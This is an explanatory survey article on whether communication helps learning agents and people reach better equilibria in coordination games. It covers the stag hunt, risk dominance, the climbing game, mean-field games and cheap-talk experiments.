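# Does communication help learning agents reach better equilibria in coordination games?

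## Coordination games and what makes one equilibrium better than another

In a coordination game, each participant does better by matching what the others do. Examples include drivers choosing which side of the road to use and robots choosing a place to meet. These games usually have several stable outcomes, and some may be better than others. A group can settle into one outcome even though every member would prefer another, because no member can do better by changing alone.

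Economists have long asked whether talking helps people avoid poor outcomes, and computer scientists now ask the same about software agents that learn by trial and error. An agent can announce what it is about to do. It can also send nearby agents its whole rule for choosing actions, with an estimate of how well that rule performs, and they can choose whether to copy it. Most of the evidence on copying comes from simulations by the Oxford computer scientists Patrick Benjamin and Alessandro Abate, beginning with *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023).

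### Games, policies and equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions available to each, and a rule that determines each agent's reward from the actions of all of them. Many games run over time. At each step, an agent is in some *state* (a position on a grid, say), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its *policy* specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted. For rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. In a one-shot game, the return is the payoff.

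A *best response* is a policy that earns the highest possible return given what everyone else does. Agents are in a *Nash equilibrium* when they all play best responses to one another, so no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. The usual reason for caring about this condition is that an agreement that fails it gives somebody a reason to break it. In *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, the game theorist Eric van Damme (1991) separates the question of which agreements are self-enforcing from two others: how players come to reach an agreement, and which one they are likely to reach. Nash's condition bears only on the first question, while communication might make a difference to the other two.

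### The stag hunt

The standard example of a game with both a good and a poor equilibrium goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can cooperate to catch a stag, or each can hunt hares alone. The version here has two hunters and uses the payoffs from economist Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Each cell gives the first hunter's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
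|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **First hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 9 to 8. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 7 to 0. A hunter who switches alone does worse in both cases, so both matched outcomes are strict Nash equilibria.

The stag equilibrium is *payoff-dominant* because it gives each hunter a higher payoff than the hare equilibrium. The hare equilibrium is *risk-dominant*, which roughly means that it is the safer choice for a hunter who is unsure what the partner will do. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives an exact test for games with two players and two actions. For each equilibrium, the test multiplies the losses that the two players would each suffer by deviating alone, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.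 Each hunter would lose 1 by deviating from stag and 7 by deviating from hare, so the products are 1 and 49, and hare is risk-dominant.

How sure does a hunter have to be? Let $p$ be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag pays $9p$ on average. Hunting hare pays $8p + 7(1-p)$, which is $7 + p$. Stag is the better choice only if

$$9p > 7 + p, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{7}{8}.$$

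A hunter who thinks the partner will cooperate four times in five should still hunt hares. At exactly 7/8, the two actions have the same expected payoff, so there is a third equilibrium in which both hunters choose stag with that probability. This equilibrium is unstable because stag is strictly better at any higher probability and hare at any lower one, which makes 7/8 the boundary between the other two equilibria.

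The threshold depends heavily on the lone stag hunter's payoff, which nobody receives in either matched outcome. *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility* (Gary Charness, 1998) used Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten, and also a variant in which the lone stag hunter gets 50 instead of 0. The variant leaves the payoffs in the matched outcomes unchanged but lowers the threshold from 7/8 to 2/3. Hare is still risk-dominant, but by a smaller margin. How good the good equilibrium is and how hard it is to reach are therefore separate properties of a game.

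Van Damme and Carlsson are not convinced that sensible players would choose stag without talking just because they know they would agree on it if they could talk. They think this argument comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one mind. As a counterexample, they offer a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You are both better off in the equilibrium where you both accept, but they expect that many people would hesitate even after a conversation. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced payoff dominance and risk dominance, ranked payoff dominance first in their 1988 theory of how to select an equilibrium. By 1993, as Charness recounts, Harsanyi had dropped it and kept only risk dominance.

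Larger groups make hunting stag riskier, so a result for two hunters does not automatically carry over to them. Suppose there are ten hunters, a hare is worth 7 whatever the others do, and the stag is worth 9 to each hunter but only if all ten take part. If the others decide independently, stag is the better choice only when each of the other nine joins with probability above 97 per cent. Van Damme and Carlsson prove more generally that when success requires everybody and the group is large enough, the safe action is risk-dominant however small its payoff. Some group tasks are less demanding, and their model also allows the chance of catching the stag to rise gradually with the number who join.

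### Pure coordination, and what "better" can mean

Other coordination games have several equally good ways to match and no safe but poor option. Game theorists call these *pure coordination* games. For example, two friends might arrange to meet at a café but forget to say which of two identical ones. Neither café is riskier, so their only difficulty is choosing the same one.

The tasks in Benjamin and Abate's first simulations are close to this kind. Agents move around a grid, one cell at a time. In "cluster", agents earn reward for gathering together, with no indication of where. In "target agreement", the grid contains several marked targets, and an agent at a target earns a reward proportional to the number of other agents there. It makes little difference which target the population picks, as long as it settles on one.

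A large population can fail to coordinate by agreeing only in part, which two friends cannot do. Suppose a simplified version of the target task has two targets six steps apart, a discount factor of 0.9, and a reward per step equal to the share of the population at the agent's own target. Sixty per cent of the agents are at one target and forty per cent at the other. An agent in the minority that stays put receives 0.4 a step, a discounted return of 4. If it walks to the other target alone, it receives nothing on the way and 0.6 a step afterwards, a return of about 3.2. The split is therefore an equilibrium. If the whole minority walked over together, each member would have a return of about 5.3, and the majority would gain as well.

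In the strictest sense, one equilibrium is better than another if every agent earns more, as when all hunt stag instead of hare. In a weaker sense, it is better if the average payoff is higher. An equilibrium that pays two agents 5 and 1 has a higher average than one that pays them 2 and 2, but the second agent would prefer the latter. Such conflicts are less common in populations of identical agents that all follow one policy, because each agent can expect much the same payoff.

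A third sense of "better" is fuller agreement, which is the easiest to mistake for the other two. In the target task, more agreement means higher payoffs. In the stag hunt, two hare hunters agree perfectly but get 7 each when they could have had 9. Evidence that communication made agents behave more alike is therefore evidence of improvement in the target task, but very little evidence of it in the stag hunt. Stability does not rank the stag hunt outcomes either, since *exploitability*, the amount one agent could gain by switching to a best response while the rest stay as they are, is zero at both all-stag and all-hare.

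### Learning from rewards

So far the agents have known the payoffs, but in *reinforcement learning* they do not. An agent acts, observes the reward, and adjusts its policy so that actions that turned out well become more likely. Many algorithms do this by keeping a running estimate of the *Q-function*, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its current policy from then on.

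The agent improves the estimate a little at a time. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, and then takes action $a'$ in the next state $s'$. It now has fresh evidence about what $a$ was worth, namely the reward plus the discounted value of where it ended up, and it moves its old estimate part of the way towards that:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

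The step size $\beta$ sets how far each update moves the policy. With few samples the estimates are rough, so a policy that looks like an improvement may not be one.

The one-shot stag hunt has no next state, so the Q-function is just two numbers, one for each action. Against a partner who hunts stag half the time, the estimate for stag settles near 4.5 and the estimate for hare near 7.5. These estimates are correct only while the partner keeps hunting stag at that rate, which may change if the partner is also learning.

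### From a crowd to a distribution

This becomes unmanageable with many agents. A thousand agents on a grid of 100 cells can be arranged in $100^{1000}$ ways, and an agent could never learn a response to each one. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games and Control* (Benjamin, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis that includes the work with Abate, reports that reinforcement learning that tracks each agent individually has been hard to scale beyond the low tens of agents.

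A *mean-field game* avoids the problem by not tracking individual agents. It assumes that the agents are interchangeable, meaning that they have the same possible actions and the same rules for reward and movement, and that no agent's reward depends on which particular agents are where. Each agent then needs to consider only the share of the population in each state. This distribution is called the *mean field*. On the grid, it is a list of 100 shares that add up to one, however many agents there are. In the limit of an infinite population, no single agent can change the shares, so each can treat them as given.

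An equilibrium of such a game is a policy $\pi^*$ paired with a distribution $\mu^*$. In the *stationary* version, where the distribution has stopped changing, the pair must meet two conditions. Write $V(\pi,\mu)$ for the expected return of an agent that follows $\pi$ while the population is spread out as $\mu$, and $P(s \mid s',a',\mu)$ for the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ after action $a'$. Then:

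$$\text{optimality:}\quad V(\pi^*,\mu^*) = \max_{\pi} V(\pi,\mu^*)$$

$$\text{stability:}\quad \mu^*(s) = \sum_{s',a'} \mu^*(s')\,\pi^*(a' \mid s')\,P(s \mid s',a',\mu^*)$$

Optimality means that an agent facing this distribution can do no better than $\pi^*$. Stability means that if everybody follows $\pi^*$, the distribution stays the same from one step to the next. An equilibrium needs both, because the policy shapes the distribution and the distribution determines which policy is best. If everyone heads for the northern target, the crowd is in the north, and heading north is the best response. The same is true of the southern target. Mean-field games can therefore have several equilibria, as the stag hunt does, and the two conditions don't determine which one the agents reach.

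Real populations are finite, so the mean-field answer is an approximation. If each agent independently has an even chance of being in a certain region, the share of 100 agents found there will typically differ from one half by about 5 percentage points. For 10,000 agents, the typical difference is half a point. The error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, as in random sampling. When rewards and movements change smoothly with the distribution, a small error in the shares produces a proportionally small error in the return. So if all $N$ agents follow the equilibrium policy, any one of them could gain an amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ by deviating. Benjamin also points out that a policy computed this way for a million agents needs no recalculation if some of them leave, and becomes more accurate if the population grows to ten million.

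The smoothness condition matters in the "cluster" task, where the reward depends on the logarithm of the share of agents in an agent's cell. This reward changes very steeply when the cell is almost empty, and Benjamin states that the constant measuring this steepness grows in proportion to $N$. The guarantee is therefore weak for cells with few agents.

### Who learns, and from whom

The simulations compare populations that learn in different ways. An *independent learner* updates its policy from its own experience and exchanges nothing with others. A *central-agent learner* (also called "centralised" in the papers) is a single agent that learns from its own samples, and a central node sends that agent's policy to the whole population. A *networked learner* learns from its own experience and also exchanges information with the agents linked to it, typically those within a certain distance.

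The field has traditionally used a central agent, which guarantees agreement because everyone always has the same policy. Benjamin objects that if one server coordinates all of a city's self-driving cars, traffic stops when that server crashes.

Benjamin defends having self-interested agents share their policies by arguing that they have no more reason to accept a policy from a central node, which the field has long assumed they would. The thesis also concentrates its mean-field-game experiments on coordination games, where an agent can raise its own reward by getting its neighbours to act as it does.

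## Why agents that learn without messages often settle on a poor equilibrium

Independent learners must learn the value of each action while their partners are also learning. Even when they all receive the same reward, they can settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another. Computer scientists have found several causes in how these agents learn. Economists found a similar tendency in populations that already know the payoffs but occasionally make mistakes.

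### Averaging over a partner's exploration

The standard example is the *climbing game* from Claus and Boutilier's *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell. The last column below gives each row's average.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
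| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

At first both learners try their actions more or less at random, so the row player's estimate for each row settles near that row's average payoff. Row 1 contains the best outcome but has the lowest average, because the row player loses 30 whenever it picks row 1 and its partner picks column 2. The column player's averages for columns 1, 2 and 3 are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, so it avoids column 1 as well.

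Both players drift towards row 3 and column 3, where they get 5. This is not an equilibrium, and if they keep exploring, they will leave it one at a time. The row player discovers that row 2 yields 6 against column 3 and switches. The column player then discovers that column 2 yields 7 against row 2 and switches too. They stop there because a player who tries its first action alone gets −30, and they can reach 11 only by switching together. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the learners followed this route and stayed at 7.

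The name for this is *relative overgeneralisation*. As *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it, it occurs when a poorer equilibrium pays more on average against an arbitrary choice by the other player. How often would the partner have to pick column 1 before row 1 looked best? If it picks column 1 with probability $p$ and divides the rest evenly, row 1 beats row 3 when

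$$11p - 15(1-p) > 2.5(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.61.$$

The partner is unlikely to get there by itself, since its own averages steer it away from column 1.

In a symmetric game with two actions, the action that does best against a randomly choosing partner is also the risk-dominant one. A stag hunter who estimates payoffs of 4.5 for stag and 7.5 for hare is therefore heading for the risk-dominant equilibrium. With three actions, the action that does best against a random partner can differ from the risk-dominant one. If you delete the third row and column from the climbing game, row 1 has the better average (−9.5 against −11.5), and the best outcome is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. The third action therefore leads the learners to the wrong equilibrium, even though neither player ends up using it.

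Learners can know that a payoff of 11 is available and still have no reason to expect their partner to choose column 1. Claus and Boutilier tested learners that observed their partner's actions and estimated the value of every cell. These learners did not perform much differently from learners without this information, because they still weighted the cells by how often the partner had chosen each column. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a more modern design, in which a *critic*, the component that estimates how good actions are, has access to everyone's actions during training. In the climbing game, the expected policy updates are the same as with separate critics.

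The size of the penalty also matters. In a second game from Claus and Boutilier, agents receive 10 for coordinating on either of two good outcomes and 2 for coordinating on a safe one, but they receive a penalty if they aim for different good outcomes. Against a partner who acts at random, the good actions have a higher average payoff than the safe action only if the penalty is below 8. In the simulations, learners reached a good outcome less often as the penalty grew.

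### Learning while the partner learns

A single Q-learner in a fixed environment will eventually estimate the value of every action correctly if it keeps trying them all and reduces its step size at a suitable rate. This guarantee no longer holds when other agents are learning too. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can treat the others as part of its environment while their behavior is fixed, but not in a training run where they are all changing at once. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, list instability and oscillation among the possible results.

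Out-of-date estimates can also undo progress in a coordination game. Suppose the hunter has estimates of 4.5 for stag and 7.5 for hare, and its partner begins to hunt stag every time. Stag is now worth 9 and hare 8. The hunter mostly hunts hare, so its estimate for hare soon rises to 8, but it revises its estimate for stag only when it tries stag. With a step size of 0.1, it needs 15 tries before its estimate for stag is higher than its estimate for hare. If it tries stag once in twenty hunts, this takes about 300 hunts, and the partner catches nothing in about 285 of them. A partner that is also learning will have gone back to hunting hare long before then.

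Claus and Boutilier give conditions under which independent learners with a common reward reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one. One condition is that exploration fades over time. But the theorem does not determine which equilibrium they reach, and as exploration fades, both agents become less likely to try the better actions at the same time.

More exploration can sometimes help. Geng and colleagues analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation keeps the shared environment prosperous. Moderate exploration kept the learners from getting stuck on defection, and could lead them to cooperate from any starting point. So the harm exploration does in the climbing game depends on that game's payoffs, particularly the −30s.

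### Equally good options

Suppose two agents in a pure coordination game each choose between two actions, and receive 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, each action earns 5 on average. Chance differences in their samples will give each agent a slight preference, but nothing ensures that they prefer the same action. More generally, Garrido-Merchán points out that a central planner can pick one of the best joint actions, whereas separate learners can calculate the value of those actions and still not know which one the others will pick.

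This is a small problem with two agents. Claus and Boutilier ran this game 100 times with learners that gradually came to favour whichever action had given higher payoffs. The agents coordinated quickly, settling on each of the two equilibria in about half the runs. Chance determined which one they reached, and the only drawback was some early mismatches.

A large population can lose more because different parts of it can break the tie differently, which can leave it stuck in a split like the 60–40 one between two targets.

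### Populations that make occasional mistakes

Economists have studied the question with simpler agents, which know the payoffs and respond to what the population is doing now. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), each agent may meet any other. Agents usually switch to whichever action is currently doing better, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ they make a mistake. Without mistakes, the population would settle on one action and stay there, but mistakes occasionally move it from one equilibrium to the other. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there does not fall to zero as $\varepsilon$ does.

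To find which equilibrium is stochastically stable, you count the mistakes needed to leave each one. With 101 hunters and Aumann's payoffs, stag is the better choice for a hunter only if more than seven-eighths of the others hunt it. If everyone is hunting stag, 13 mistakes are enough to make the rest switch to hare, because each remaining stag hunter then has only 87 stag hunters among the other 100. If everyone is hunting hare, 88 mistakes are needed to make the rest switch to stag. These events have probabilities of order $\varepsilon^{13}$ and $\varepsilon^{88}$, so the population leaves the stag equilibrium far more readily than the hare equilibrium. In the long run it spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

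The same count works for any two-action coordination game of this kind. In a large enough population, the risk-dominant equilibrium always prevails, because more than half the population must err to dislodge it, compared with fewer than half for the other equilibrium. Weidenholzer (2010) reports in the survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* that H. Peyton Young also reached the risk-dominant outcome in 1993, using agents who belong to separate groups, such as buyers and sellers, and respond to an incomplete sample of past play.

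However, the long run can take a very long time to arrive. If every hunter revises its choice each period and errs one time in a hundred, 13 of the 101 will err together about once in 30 billion periods. Larger populations need more simultaneous mistakes, so they take even longer. Ellison (1993) therefore concluded in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that history largely determines what large populations do when anyone can meet anyone. A population that starts with everyone hunting stag will, for any practical purpose, stay there. If the hunters instead start by choosing at random, the share hunting stag is well below the seven-eighths threshold, and the population moves directly to hunting hares.

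Ellison then placed the agents on a ring, where each one interacts only with its $k$ nearest neighbours on either side. Let $k$ be 1 and suppose everyone hunts stag until one agent hunts hare by mistake. Its two neighbours now each face one stag hunter and one hare hunter, so their best response is hare, and either will switch if it revises its choice before the first agent returns to stag. The next agents along then face the same choice, and hare hunting can spread all the way round the ring.

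In general, $k$ adjacent mistakes are enough to start the spread of a risk-dominant action. Reversing the spread is much harder, because any $k+1$ adjacent agents who still use that action will keep using it and spread it again. With 101 agents and $k = 1$, Weidenholzer counts one mistake to reach the hare equilibrium and at least 50 to leave it. At an error rate of 1 per cent, at least one agent on the ring makes a mistake in about two periods out of three, and the wait does not get longer as the ring grows.

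*Building Stable Conventions* notes that agents settle on the safe equilibrium in the long run on any network if they play best responses and all mistakes are equally likely. Limiting such agents to local partners therefore doesn't lead them to the better equilibrium, and on the ring they reach the safe one sooner. Agents that copy successful neighbours instead of playing best responses can settle on a different outcome.

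This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that mistakes are equally likely at both equilibria. Weidenholzer describes an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who argued that agents may err less when they are doing well. Suppose that hunters err with probability $\varepsilon$ at the hare equilibrium but only $\varepsilon^7$ at the stag equilibrium. The chance of leaving stag is then of order $\varepsilon^{91}$ and the chance of leaving hare is of order $\varepsilon^{88}$, so the prediction reverses. A seventh power is an extreme difference, but a square is enough in the survey's example, where the original counts of mistakes are 40 and 60.

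Adding an action can also reverse the prediction, even if that action is worse than the alternatives whatever anyone else does. Weidenholzer gives a game in which a single agent choosing such an action makes the payoff-dominant action the best response for everyone else. Results for two-action games are therefore a poor guide to games with many actions, as the climbing game also shows.

*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that when one equilibrium is payoff-dominant and also gives better protection against bad outcomes, large populations select it whatever their attitudes to risk.

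### Remedies that need no messages

If low rewards often come from a partner's exploration, a learner can give them less weight. Judging each row of the climbing game by the best reward it has ever produced gives values of 11, 7 and 5, which puts row 1 first. Most methods are less optimistic. *Hysteretic* Q-learning, for example, moves an estimate by a full step after a better reward than expected and by a smaller step after a worse one. If the downward step is a tenth of the upward one, the row player's estimates against a random partner settle near 6.7, 4.8 and 4.2, and row 1 still comes first. If the downward step is a fifth of the upward one, rows 1 and 3 tie at about 3.6. The right amount of optimism therefore depends on the penalties, which the learner doesn't know in advance. When rewards are noisy, too much optimism can also make a poor action look good after a lucky draw.

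Claus and Boutilier also found that purely optimistic agents did badly in their penalty game, which has two outcomes tied for best, because each agent could be optimistic about a different one. Agents that combined optimism with beliefs about what their partner would do reached one of the best outcomes every time, but they had to observe their partner's actions.

The problem persists in agents that use neural networks. In *CURO*, Shi and Liu (2022) found relative overgeneralisation both in methods that learn action values and in methods that adjust policies directly. They avoided it by first training agents on versions of the task with altered rewards. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applied optimistic updates to a neural-network learner in a repeated climbing game. The learner earned 275, against 175, 175 and 150 for the three comparison methods. These totals are in the ratio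 11 to 7 to 7 to 6, as you would expect if the optimistic agents had found the best cell, worth 11, and the others had settled on the cells worth 7 and 6.

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents an algorithm for games in which all agents have the same favourite outcome. Each agent trains as though the others will choose the actions that make this outcome possible. In the stag hunt, an agent therefore compares a payoff of 9 for stag with 8 for hare and ignores the chance of hunting stag alone. The algorithm reached a best equilibrium in a range of one-shot games and earned higher returns than seven other algorithms across a wider set of tasks. The approach depends on agents agreeing about which equilibrium is best.

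Researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested VDN and QMIX, two standard algorithms that combine the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. Both solved a simple matrix game but chose poor joint actions when mismatches were penalized. Optimistic exploration found the best joint actions in the game with penalties. *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the climbing game as a hard test and reports that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes.

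Independent learning sometimes performs about as well as optimistic learning. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), optimism steered agents away from poor equilibria on a grid. But when two agents had to keep a ball centred on a table, the best optimistic version scored 169.2, hysteretic learning 167.9 and ordinary independent Q-learning 167.1. These gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

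Some newer methods build on Bergin and Lipman's objection by making agents explore less when they are doing well. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) simulated a stag hunt with a threshold of two-thirds. Standard learners spent most of their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium, but when learners also took account of how satisfactory their payoffs were, they spent most of it at the payoff-dominant one. The simulation covered only one game with one group of settings.

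*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies agents that hold beliefs about one another's policies and discard beliefs that fit the evidence badly. They sometimes try new beliefs even when their current ones fit, but less often when their return is higher. The paper proves that if all agents use the same exploration rule, then as exploration and testing errors become rare, the agents spend nearly all their time at approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible. In the stag hunt, this favours stag, where the worst-off player gets 9 instead of 7. The agents need no messages, but they must know the game well enough to calculate a response and must receive some signal of what the others did. The theorem also implies that competing firms will learn to collude, so the equilibrium that is best for the learners may be bad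 for their customers.

An agent can also account for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. A hunter might keep hunting stag for a while despite getting lower rewards, because this teaches its partner that hunting stag is worthwhile. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) show in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* that correcting for this effect makes learners more likely to come within range of the better equilibrium, provided that the correction points in the right direction locally. They then phase out the correction so that ordinary learning can take the agents the rest of the way.

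The better equilibrium can still be risky. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents on a stag hunt played over time. The most risk-averse agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, while less cautious ones settled on stag and earned about 60. When the experimenters made the partner err, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply and the hare hunters' hardly changed. Two comparison methods without the risk-averse design also learned to hunt stag, but this was an easy case because, in a single round with these payoffs, stag is worth hunting if the partner is more than 50% likely to join in. In Aumann's version, a probability of seven-eighths is needed.

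Conventional independent learners are therefore a weak baseline for a study of communication. If agents with messages beat the independent learners on a task with heavy penalties for mismatches, optimistic learners without messages might have done so too. Messages are more likely to improve on optimism when several outcomes are equally good, because optimism doesn't help agents choose the same one.

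Communication might also help after training. Lee, Sathish and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a team trained to act separately has no way to realign when its goals or surroundings change, however well it was trained. They focus on teams that an operator already monitors, such as warehouse robots, and favour signals from a central coordinator over messages between the agents.

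## Announcing intentions before play: theory and experiments with people

Suppose the two hunters can talk before they set out, and one of them announces, "I will hunt stag." The announcement doesn't change the payoffs in the table, and the speaker is still free to hunt hare. Economists call messages like this *cheap talk*. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it can still change what the listener does, and that a speaker whose interests are close to the listener's will often lose by misleading them. They reject some economists' argument that cheap talk can't matter because a speaker who is free to lie has no reason to be honest. They also reject others' assumption that people who can talk will always agree on the best equilibrium and keep to it.

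### When an announcement is believable

In 1988 Joseph Farrell argued that an announcement is believable if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. A partner who believes "I will hunt stag" will hunt stag too. The speaker would then get 9 from hunting stag but 8 from hunting hare, and so has a reason to do as promised. Farrell and Rabin call such a message *self-committing*.

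Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes the model behind this argument. One player suggests what everybody should do. The others believe the suggestion if following it would be rational for everyone who believed it, and otherwise they ignore it. If some equilibrium gives the speaker the highest payoff they could reasonably hope for, they get it. In the stag hunt that payoff is 9, and a suggestion from one hunter would be enough to reach it.

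Farrell and Rabin add a stricter test. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not when it is false. In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. If Susan says she is going to the second restaurant and Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going to the third, she would not want to send him to the second. Her message passes both tests, and they each get a payoff of 3. Without talking, they might both go to the station because it is the obvious place to meet, and get 1 each.

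A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. Suppose two colleagues each choose high or low effort, and each does better with low effort whatever the other does. A colleague who promises high effort has no reason to keep the promise, but would still like the other to believe it.

### Aumann's objection and the replies

Aumann pointed out in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* that the announcement "I will hunt stag" passes only one of the tests. Even a hunter who plans to hunt hare wants the partner to hunt stag, because the hunter then gets 8 rather than the 7 from both hunting hare. That hunter therefore has good reason to announce stag. If hunters make the same announcement whatever they plan to do, the partner learns nothing from it.

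Suppose the listener thinks that half of all hunters plan to hunt stag. If everyone announces stag, the listener's estimate stays at one half, below the seven-eighths needed to make stag worthwhile. An announcement of stag would raise the estimate to seven-eighths only if at least six out of seven hare hunters admitted their plans. Harsanyi credited Aumann's argument with persuading him to drop payoff dominance.

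Farrell accepted the objection for a hunter who decides what to hunt and then what to say, but thought the matter much less clear for one who speaks first. That hunter has no settled plan to hide, and does best by hunting stag if he expects to be believed. If he expects disbelief, he will hunt hare, which makes the disbelief correct. Both positions are therefore internally consistent, as Charness (2000) notes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, and the outcome depends on what people believe about one another.

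Ellingsen and Östling (2010), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, explain why listeners might believe announcements. They assume that people reason only a few steps ahead and tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. A level-zero player picks an action at random and announces it honestly. A level-one player thinks everyone else is at level zero, and so believes their announcements. A level-one speaker expects the listener to choose at random, so hare has the higher expected payoff (7.5, against 4.5 for stag), and the speaker honestly announces hare. A level-two speaker expects the listener to believe the message, and so announces stag and hunts it. A level-two listener who hears "stag" also hunts stag, because in this model the listener thinks only an honest level-zero speaker would have a reason to send that message.

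One-way messages therefore lead any two players of level two or above to choose stag. Two-way messages can also help level-one players, because each player then hears an announcement before choosing.

Ellingsen and Östling think that messages work mainly by reassuring people. In another of their games, one player can take a certain 10 or try for 11, but gets 0 if the partner makes a mistake that would also cost the partner money. A player who was certain that the partner would avoid this mistake would try for 11 without any message. But trying for 11 earns more on average only if the partner gets it right more than 91% of the time, and Ellingsen and Östling expect many people to want reassurance first.

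### Why babbling is always possible

Equilibrium analysis can't settle this dispute, because every game with cheap talk has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the speaker picks messages at random and the listener ignores them. The speaker gains nothing by choosing messages carefully when the listener ignores them, and the listener has no reason to pay attention to random messages. Adding messages to a game therefore never removes an equilibrium, and two hunters who ignore each other's messages can still end up hunting hares.

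Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when people share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. Listeners first take a message such as "I will hunt stag" in its ordinary meaning, then decide whether to believe it by asking whether the speaker has a motive to lie.

This defence doesn't apply when messages have no prior meaning. Crawford describes experiments in which Andreas Blume and colleagues scrambled the message labels so that participants couldn't rely on a common language. Informative communication usually emerged anyway, though more slowly. However, the speakers were reporting private information rather than their plans.

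### Experiments with pairs

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, tested messages in a stag hunt where the safe action paid 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky action paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, pairs reached the better equilibrium 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player announced a plan and 90% when both did. One-way messages became less effective as people gained experience, since pairs using them had reached the better equilibrium 65% of the time in the first 11 rounds.

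Crawford again uses reassurance to explain the advantage of two-way messages. A hunter who speaks but hears nothing back must still guess whether the partner was convinced.

Two-way messages work less well when people must choose between equilibria that favour different players. In the *battle of the sexes*, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Crawford reports coordination rates of 95% with one-way messages, 55% with two-way messages and 41% with none. When both speak at once, each tends to name their own favourite. Simultaneous announcements can also clash in pure coordination games, where the players have no conflict of interest. Farrell and Rabin note that this problem disappears if those players can keep talking.

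A suggestion from an outsider can also help. In an experiment by Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio, also covered in Crawford's survey, publicly suggesting one of three equally good equilibria raised coordination from 40% to 98%. Suggestions of inefficient equilibria succeeded at most a quarter of the time, so the participants were not simply obeying.

Cooper and colleagues' game does not fully test Aumann's objection, because a player who chooses the safe action gets 800 either way and so gains nothing by lying. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) compared that game with one in which a player could gain by lying. In the second game, a hare hunter gets 900 if the partner hunts stag and 700 if the partner hunts hare. The threshold for hunting stag is seven-eighths, as in Aumann's version. Students in Manchester played ten rounds, each with a different partner.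 In the sessions with messages, both players announced their plans simultaneously by computer.

People announced stag about equally often in the two games, 86% of the time in Cooper's and 81% in the Aumann-type game. But when both partners announced stag, both then played it 137 out of 148 times in Cooper's game and only 32 out of 130 times in the Aumann-type game.

In the Aumann-type game, messages also raised the share of mismatches from 27% to 47%. The frequencies that Clark and colleagues report imply that messages slightly lowered the average payoff, from about 649 points a round to 638. In Cooper's game, messages raised the average from about 684 to 886.

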